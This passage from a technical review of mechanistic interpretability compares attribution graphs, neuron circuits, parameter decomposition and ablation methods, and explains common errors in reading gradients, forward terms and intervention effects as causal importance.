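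Connecting the scores to the graph requires knowing which heads carry each edge. The number of possible chains of heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by replacing transcoders with sparse autoencoders, which extract features from the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans a single layer. However, the path through an MLP is then no longer linear, so the edge may be valid only very close to the original input.

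Their interventions also ran into self-repair. They had to change between 3% and 10% of Haiku's heads to stop it from repeating "Sally". When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many, which suggests that other heads had been compensating.

Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* presents another extension, from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University. It adds learned attention features to the graph as nodes alongside the transcoder features.

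Even when attention is decomposed, the graphs leave things out. They normally show only active features, although a feature's inactivity can be decisive. In Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features, which helps explain why the model answers. Error nodes can also hide the computation. When Ameisen and colleagues traced Haiku's refusal of a deliberately garbled request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes.

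Even a complete graph would cover only one prompt. Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors call the graphs "execution traces" in a review of replications by five organizations. A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general.

### Neurons as nodes

A graph whose nodes are the model's own neurons needs no error nodes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds such graphs without training a transcoder, using the rules of RelP, including the one that freezes attention weights. A transcoder edge ends before the target's nonlinearity, but an edge between neurons passes through it, so the edge's weight depends on RelP's rules.

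Arora and colleagues tested the method on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They kept the highest-scoring neurons, set all the others to their means, and measured how much of the logit difference remained. About 200 neurons preserved nearly all of it, while circuits made from entries of the MLPs' output vectors had to be about 100 times larger. This makes sense because the activation function acts on each neuron separately, whereas nothing gives individual entries of the output vector a special role. RelP also found smaller circuits than integrated gradients, using one backward pass instead of ten. But on a separate benchmark whose nodes are attention heads and whole MLPs, RelP and ordinary edge attribution patching had the same average error, 0.08.

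The paper also compares two definitions of an edge. With an additional stop-gradient on the MLPs between source and target, an edge measures only the direct connection. Without it, the edge also includes every path through other neurons, which Arora and colleagues call the total effect. The total effect is still computed with frozen coefficients, so it does not measure what happens when the neuron is removed. Only direct edges add up correctly in a graph, because total-effect edges count shared paths more than once. Direct edges also did better in the experiment, where about 100,000 of them preserved more than 80% of the model's performance.

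Some attribution graphs include indirect paths in their edges. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) studies what changes between a base model and a reasoning model, and its edges deliberately include paths through the base model's MLPs. Edge weights from two papers are therefore comparable only if both papers stop the gradient at the same places.

In a case study modelled on Anthropic's work, Arora and colleagues traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The method selected 257 neurons. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Multiplying a group's activations by a constant changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, led the model to name capitals of other states. Arora and colleagues chose the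 constant for each group from a range between −4 and 4, so this experiment too is better evidence of the direction of an effect than of its size.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found that neuron circuits vary greatly from one example to the next. They scored neurons on 1,000 examples of each of six tasks in five models and kept the top 10% for each example as its circuit. The neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit. For heads and whole MLPs, the share was 78% or 89%, depending on the scoring method. Removing a task's recurring neurons still damaged that task far more than removing another task's recurring neurons did.

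The scoring method also made a large difference. RelP and EAP-IG, the integrated-gradients method for edges, scored heads and MLPs on the same example with an average rank correlation of only 0.36. The two methods' circuits for one task overlapped less than EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks.

### Crediting the selection as well as the values

*Every Component Is a Lookup* builds a graph of whole heads and MLPs with a procedure called UNPACK, which needs no gradients or training. It writes both kinds of block as $\varphi(S)\,U$, where the scores $S$ select among the values $U$. In a head, $S$ contains the attention scores. In an MLP, $S$ contains the neurons' inputs and $U$ contains their fixed output vectors.

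UNPACK holds the selection $\varphi(S)$ at its observed value but still assigns credit to the components that produced the scores. It starts with each component's direct logit attribution and passes this credit backwards. At every head, a third goes to the components behind the query, a third to those behind the key and a third to those behind the value. UNPACK can therefore credit the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit for steering attention, which is impossible when the attention weights are simply frozen. On 100 prompts, excluding layer 0 heads, the S-inhibition heads had a median rank of 1 among the heads that feed the name movers' queries and 10 among those that feed the keys. This agrees with the path patching results of Wang and colleagues, which showed that these heads act on the queries. The agreement supports the ranking within each branch but not the division between branches,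 because the equal thirds are a convention.

The correlations of 0.72 to 0.96 with ablation mentioned earlier are for a different quantity. There, the connection from a component to a later head is the standard deviation, across positions, of what the component adds to that head's attention scores. The connection to a later MLP is the length of the vector that the component adds to the neurons' inputs. Neither quantity is signed or is a term in a sum. The correlations were higher for MLPs (0.86 to 0.96) than for attention (0.72 to 0.86), where a change in the scores passes through the softmax before it affects the output.

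The credit isn't fully conserved either. When positive and negative inputs nearly cancel, dividing by their sum produces very large shares, so UNPACK sets a minimum for the denominator, 0.8 times the sum of the absolute values. For the neuron with inputs 3 and −1, this raises the denominator from 2 to 3.2. The inputs then receive 94% and −31% of the neuron's credit, and the remaining 37% is lost. Without the minimum, the credit would be conserved, but in a test on 15 prompts the resulting ranking of input tokens was close to chance. All settings of the factor at 0.2 or more did well.

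The paper also shows that high credit need not mean importance for the task. It compared IOI prompts with control prompts in which no name repeats, and measured the credit that flows into the S-inhibition heads. The average share of head 3.0, which detects repeated names, fell from 4.4% on IOI prompts to 0.2% on the controls, and that of induction head 5.5 fell from 3.0% to 0.3%. The share of head 0.1, in the first layer, rose from 10.8% to 14.7%. First-layer heads generally kept their high credit whether or not the task was present, much as a bias would. On a single IOI prompt, credit alone does not distinguish them from the heads that respond to the repetition. Telling them apart requires a matched prompt without the task, and the paper has no such control for the greater-than task.

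## Mistakes that come from taking one quantity for another

High credit in a graph doesn't show that a component matters for the task, and every other quantity defined so far can be misread in a similar way. These mistakes are usually wrong conclusions drawn from correct numbers, so a more accurate estimate of the same quantity would not help.

### "It has a large forward term, so the model needs it"

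A component's forward term describes the intact run, whereas its necessity depends on how the output changes when the component is removed and the rest of the network responds. When Gong and colleagues removed GPT-2 small's three name mover heads, the logit difference fell by only a ninth of the sum of those heads' forward terms.

*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager et al., 2023) describes a head whose terms are especially misleading. Head 0.2, in the first layer of a four-layer transformer, writes a vector to the residual stream, and six of the eight heads in layer 2 then write roughly the opposite. After these heads, about 0.12 of the vector remains. If these heads' values are computed without the vector, 0.91 remains, so most of the erasure is a response to it. On average, the erasure cancels about 61% of head 0.2's term.

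For the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", head 0.2 has a large term in favour of "bottom" over "top". Janiak and colleagues gave the head unrelated text as input 300 times, and the term stayed about the same. The same replacement strongly changed the terms of other heads. Head 0.2 therefore favours "bottom" after almost any text. The head may still be necessary, because a constant vector can matter as a bias does. Testing this requires setting the head's output to zero and letting every later layer recompute.

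In reward models, the rankings by forward terms and by patching effects can be unrelated or even opposed. Besides the results for ArmoRM, *reward-lens* reports an average rank correlation of −0.256 between the two in a second model, Skywork.

Removing a component can have a clear effect even if the component isn't necessary. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studied learned features in GPT-2 that respond to particular names in the IOI task. Removing one feature lowered the logit difference by an average of 0.67 on prompts where its name was the answer. Removing 15 features together lowered the average over all prompts from 3.71 to 3.33, and the model still answered 98.4% of them correctly. The paper concludes that the features contribute but are not collectively necessary. The joint test is weaker than it looks, because each feature matters only for its own name, so most of the 15 are irrelevant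 on any given prompt. A stronger test would remove every feature that promotes "Mary" from prompts where the answer is "Mary". Researchers would also need to decide in advance whether "necessary" means necessary for the size of the logit difference or for the right answer.

### "Its gradient is zero, so the model doesn't use it"

A zero gradient means only that a tiny change has no first-order effect. At (1, 1), the gradient of $\min(1,x_1+x_2)$ is zero with respect to both inputs, but setting both inputs to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0.

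This problem led one line of research to change its measure. Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into parts that add up to the original weights, and looks for a split in which each input requires only a few of the parts. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) selected those parts with gradient attributions. It acknowledged that these are first-order approximations of ablation and become unreliable when, for example, a softmax saturates. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced them with a definition based on ablation. Each part $c$ has a *causal importance* $g_c$ between 0 and 1, and the method multiplies the part by

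$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c, \qquad 0\le r_c\le 1$$

The output must stay nearly the same for every choice of $r_c$. Any combination of parts with $g_c=0$ can therefore be removed, wholly or partly, while parts with $g_c=1$ must stay. There are too many combinations to test, so the method draws the $r_c$ at random during training. Small networks learn to predict the $g_c$, and a penalty keeps these values as low as possible.

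We can apply this definition to the minimum function by multiplying each input by its own $m_c$. In the worst case both $r_c$ are zero and the total input is $g_1+g_2$, so the output stays at 1 only if $g_1+g_2\ge1$. This condition shows that the pair matters, which neither the gradients nor the single removals show. It doesn't determine how to divide the importance between the inputs, because (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) all satisfy it. That depends on the penalty, which is the sum of the $g_c^{\,p}$. The penalty is smallest when one input is kept in full if $p$ is below 1, and when the two are split evenly if $p$ is above 1.

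Random removals can also miss the combinations that do the most damage. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) therefore uses an optimizer to search for these combinations in a language model with 67 million parameters. After "The princess lost", the intact model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. With only six parts of the weights left on, the probability rose to 0.895. When the optimizer chose how much of each other part to keep, it fell below 0.0005. When 150 parts were left intact instead of six, the optimizer lowered it only to 0.443.

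The six parts are sufficient in one particular setting, but the model may still use the others. However, Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a strong enough optimizer can exploit random interference from parts that play no real role, and they leave open how much robustness to require. To support a claim that the model doesn't use a component, researchers therefore need to test removals of realistic size, removing the component both alone and together with possible backups, and report which combinations they tried.

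### "Changing it changes the output, so we know what it computes"

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish a component's *causal relevance* from its *causal role*. A component is relevant if changing it affects the behaviour. Its role is the operation it performs, and one effect is usually compatible with several roles. In their neuroscience example, temporarily silencing a brain region in zebra finches disrupts the birds' song at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing disturbs downstream regions, so the immediate effect doesn't show that the silenced region produces the song.

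In a similar case, the 67-million-parameter model predicts ">" after "< u , v" with a probability of 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues removed the parts of each attention layer's output matrix that their graph contained at the last position.

- Removing those in layer 2 lowered the probability of ">" to 0.02. The probability of ")" rose from 0.079 to 0.279, and that of "]" from 0.015 to 0.075. The model still expected a closing bracket but no longer knew which kind.
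- Removing those in layer 3 also destroyed the prediction, but nearly all of the damage came from a single part. With that part left in place, the probability fell only to 0.498. The part has strong connections to many later ones, and Bushnaq and colleagues think it mainly sets the typical size of the activations.

The two interventions have similar effects on ">", but only one removes information about the bracket. The change in other outputs distinguishes them. Hu and colleagues recommend planning for this by first stating the supposed operation, then deriving from it which later quantities should change and which should not.

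Replacing only part of what a head does can also narrow down its role. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* studies how the counts of two symbols in a prompt shift Pythia-410M's preference between two answer words. It replaced either the attention weights of selected heads or the values they write, and scored how well each replacement reproduced the shift, with 1 for a perfect match. For three of the four symbol orders, replacing the values scored 0.85 to 0.92, while replacing the attention weights scored 0.12 to 0.35. These heads therefore act mainly through what they write. The paper notes that its tests don't show whether the selected heads process the evidence or only help to write the answer.

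### "The scores add up to the output, so each one is a causal share"

Scores with the correct sum account for the difference between the output and its value at the baseline, but they provide little information about the output at any other input. Take $f(x)=x$ and $h(x)=3x-2x^2$, both of which are 0 at $x=0$ and 1 at $x=1$. With zero as the baseline, any method whose scores sum correctly must give $x=1$ a score of 1 for both functions. Yet raising $x$ from 1 to 1.1 raises $f$ to 1.1 and lowers $h$ to 0.88. With several inputs, a score can also differ from the effect of removing that input alone, as the Shapley values for the AND gate did.

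*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that, for reasonably rich classes of models, the scores from some attribution methods do not by themselves justify concluding that a user can predict the model's response to changed inputs better than by guessing. That conclusion requires strong extra assumptions about the training method or the data. The result covers methods whose scores have the right sum and which, in a model without interactions, score each feature as if it were considered alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, are two examples. In a particular network, the scores may still predict the effects of interventions well, but finding out requires running the interventions.

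CODEC, a method for analysing hidden neurons, is a useful exercise in identifying which quantity a method computes. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) applies it mainly to image classifiers and describes a neuron's contribution as "a direct causal measure". The standard version computes integrated gradients of the top class's logit with respect to the hidden units, using ten steps, then sums the scores within each channel of a layer.

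CODEC's standard contribution scores are designed to sum to the logit, as forward terms do. They use gradients, but average them along a path from the baseline to the layer's observed state, so they aren't sensitivities at the image. Their total is causal in the sense that it measures the effect of moving the whole layer from one state to the other. Because all the units move together along the path, each score is a share of this joint effect, not the effect of removing that unit alone. The paper also includes a variant, ActGrad, which multiplies gradient by activation and so belongs to the differential decomposition.

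Melander and colleagues provide separate causal evidence. They extract recurring patterns from the contributions, then remove the channels with the most weight in a pattern. For the class "black widow", removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy but had little effect on other classes. Across classes, channels chosen this way were better targets than channels chosen by their activations. The result supports using contributions to choose what to remove, but it doesn't show whether a channel with twice the score has twice the effect.

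### "It comes from backpropagation, so it is a sensitivity"

A backward pass gives a sensitivity only if it uses true derivatives. If it holds some coefficients fixed, it gives a forward term, as with the edges that Ameisen and colleagues compute using stop-gradients. In the earlier RMSNorm example at (3, 4), a backward pass that treats the scale as a constant gives the second input a score of 1.13 for the second output. If that score were a sensitivity, a 1% increase in the input would raise the output by 0.0113, but the actual increase is 0.0040.

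The presence of stop-gradients doesn't settle the matter either. The graphs of Bushnaq and colleagues give the edge from part $c'$ to part $c$ the weight

$$\left(\frac{\partial a_c}{\partial a_{c'}}\right)^{\!*} a_{c'}\; g_{c'}$$

where $a$ is a part's activation, $g$ its causal importance, and the star means that gradients stop at all other parts. This removes indirect paths, but gradients still flow through the softmax, so parts of the key matrices receive edges. These weights are direct sensitivities multiplied by the activation and the importance, and they need not add up to the target's activation. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that they underestimate the effect of removal when a softmax saturates. The project thus moved to ablation for deciding which parts matter, and kept gradients for drawing the connections between them.

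Two quick tests show what a backpropagated score measures. The first is to add up the scores and compare the sum with the output. Jantsch and colleagues report a normalized gap between the two of 0.73 for their own method, 1.01 for gradient times input and 6.59 for plain gradients. If these are fractions of the logit, scores that summed to almost zero would give a gap of about 1, and even a gap of 0.73 leaves most of the logit unexplained. The second test is to change the component by 1% and check whether the output changes by 1% of the score. Neither test measures how well the scores predict the effect of removing a component. Jantsch and colleagues checked this separately and found a rank correlation of 0.905 with activation patching among the heads that had an effect, with the same sign for every head.

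### "The two methods disagree, so one of them is wrong"

Two correct measurements can disagree if they measure different things. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained four-layer transformers to reverse or sort sequences of numbers, then compared the size of the loss gradient for each head and MLP with the fall in accuracy after ablating it. The average rank correlation was 0.72 for reversal but 0.27 for sorting, and one sorting model had a correlation of −0.18. Ye concludes that gradients fail to identify the important components on sorting, the harder task.

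The gradient in this study is taken with respect to the component's weights, not its output. If a head's output is $W_{\text{out}}h$ and $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that output, then at a single position

$$\big\|\nabla_{W_{\text{out}}}\mathcal{L}\big\| = \|\delta\|\,\|h\|, \qquad \text{estimated change in loss after removal} = -\,\delta\cdot W_{\text{out}}h$$

A head with $W_{\text{out}}=0$ writes nothing, so removing it changes nothing, but its weight gradient can still be large. The comparison also pairs the gradient of a loss with a change in accuracy, and an unsigned norm with a signed effect. Ye acknowledges that the gradient norm measures sensitivity to changes in the parameters, and tests it because pruning methods often use it to decide what to delete. The results are a good reason for caution about that practice. They are much weaker evidence about gradient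 times activation, because testing that would require comparing it with ablation on the same output.

Ye's sorting models contain strong interactions. Removing one of the attention heads that the gradient ranked too high lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing all such heads in a model lowered it by 43.8. Ye counts 35 of these heads across ten models, or 3.5 per model, so if their effects were additive, removing them all would lower accuracy by about 11 points. The measured drop is roughly four times that. Ye describes it as 14 times what the individual results predict, but that figure comes from dividing the effect of the whole group by the average effect of one head.

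Papers sometimes use the same name for different quantities. In *Explaining the Explainer*, van Breda and Acar (2026) studied a transformer that reads numerical data and writes a formula to fit them. They looked for the components that make it write an operator such as "sin", using their own search method and what they call direct logit attribution, which replaces one component at a time and records the change in the logit. Direct logit attribution produced much larger circuits than their search method, but this version of it measures an intervention effect, so the result provides no evidence about forward terms.

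The effects of single components can be a poor guide to what a set of them will do. Van Breda and Acar replaced every component with its average and then restored them one by one, starting with those that had the largest single effects. For "sin", restoring the first 50 brought no improvement, and the model needed almost all of its components to reach the required accuracy. Their own method, which tests whole sets, found a circuit of 57 components. A simpler search, which removes components one at a time and tests each removal in the already reduced network, found one of 56. The single effects may be perfectly accurate for the intact network, but if components work only together, as in an AND gate, restoring some of them achieves nothing until the others are restored too.

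*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* avoids such conflicts by using attribution only to make a shortlist. It ranks Pythia-410M's 384 heads by how much their direct logit attribution differs between two symbol counts and keeps the top 192. Single-head interventions reduce these to 48, and a search that intervenes on several heads at once selects at most 12, based on how much of the shift ablation removes and how well patching reproduces it. For one symbol order, a single head was enough, and ablating it removed 91% of the shift. For another, ablating 12 heads removed only 66%.

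The paper also proves that if normalization and later layers alter the effect of an intervention by at most $\varepsilon$, the effect differs from the summed attribution by at most $\varepsilon$. Since $\varepsilon$ is not guaranteed to be small, the paper compares the effect with the summed attribution on 500 sets of heads for each symbol order. The correlations were 0.84 to 0.92 for ablation and 0.76 to 0.88 for patching, far higher than in *reward-lens*. This is probably because both quantities here describe the same contrast between two symbol counts, so whatever a head writes regardless of the count cancels out.

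### Matching the measurement to the question

An experiment can also measure the right quantity badly. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) warns that code meant to remove one head can easily set a block of numbers to zero after the attention layer's output matrix instead of before it. Each head has its own block before the matrix, but afterward every number mixes contributions from all the heads, so zeroing a block there doesn't isolate any of them. The paper also recommends a continuous measure that isn't already near its maximum, because accuracy stays the same when confidence falls but the top answer doesn't change. The effect should exceed that of matched control heads on data not used to choose the head.

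| Question | Quantity | Baseline | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| What adds up to this logit difference? | Forward terms, with the splitting rule stated | None for a frozen-coefficient split | Compare the sum with the output; try another rule |
| What would a slight change do? | Gradient times the change | The current value | Make a 1% change |
| Does the model need this component here? | Removal effect with later layers recomputed | Mean or best constant; zero if its constant output counts | Matched controls, new prompts, a continuous measure |
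| Does it have backups? | Joint removal effect | The same type for every component | Compare with the sum of single effects |
| Does it carry a particular piece of information? | Activation patching | A prompt that differs only in that respect | Run both noising and denoising |
| What does it compute? | Effects on chosen paths and later quantities | Values for which rival accounts predict different results | Test what should stay the same as well as what should change |
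| Is this circuit enough? | Performance with everything else replaced | Mean or altered-prompt values | Vary which outside components are replaced |
| How can we divide a joint effect? | Shapley values or integrated gradients | A stated reference state | Report the interactions and try another reference |
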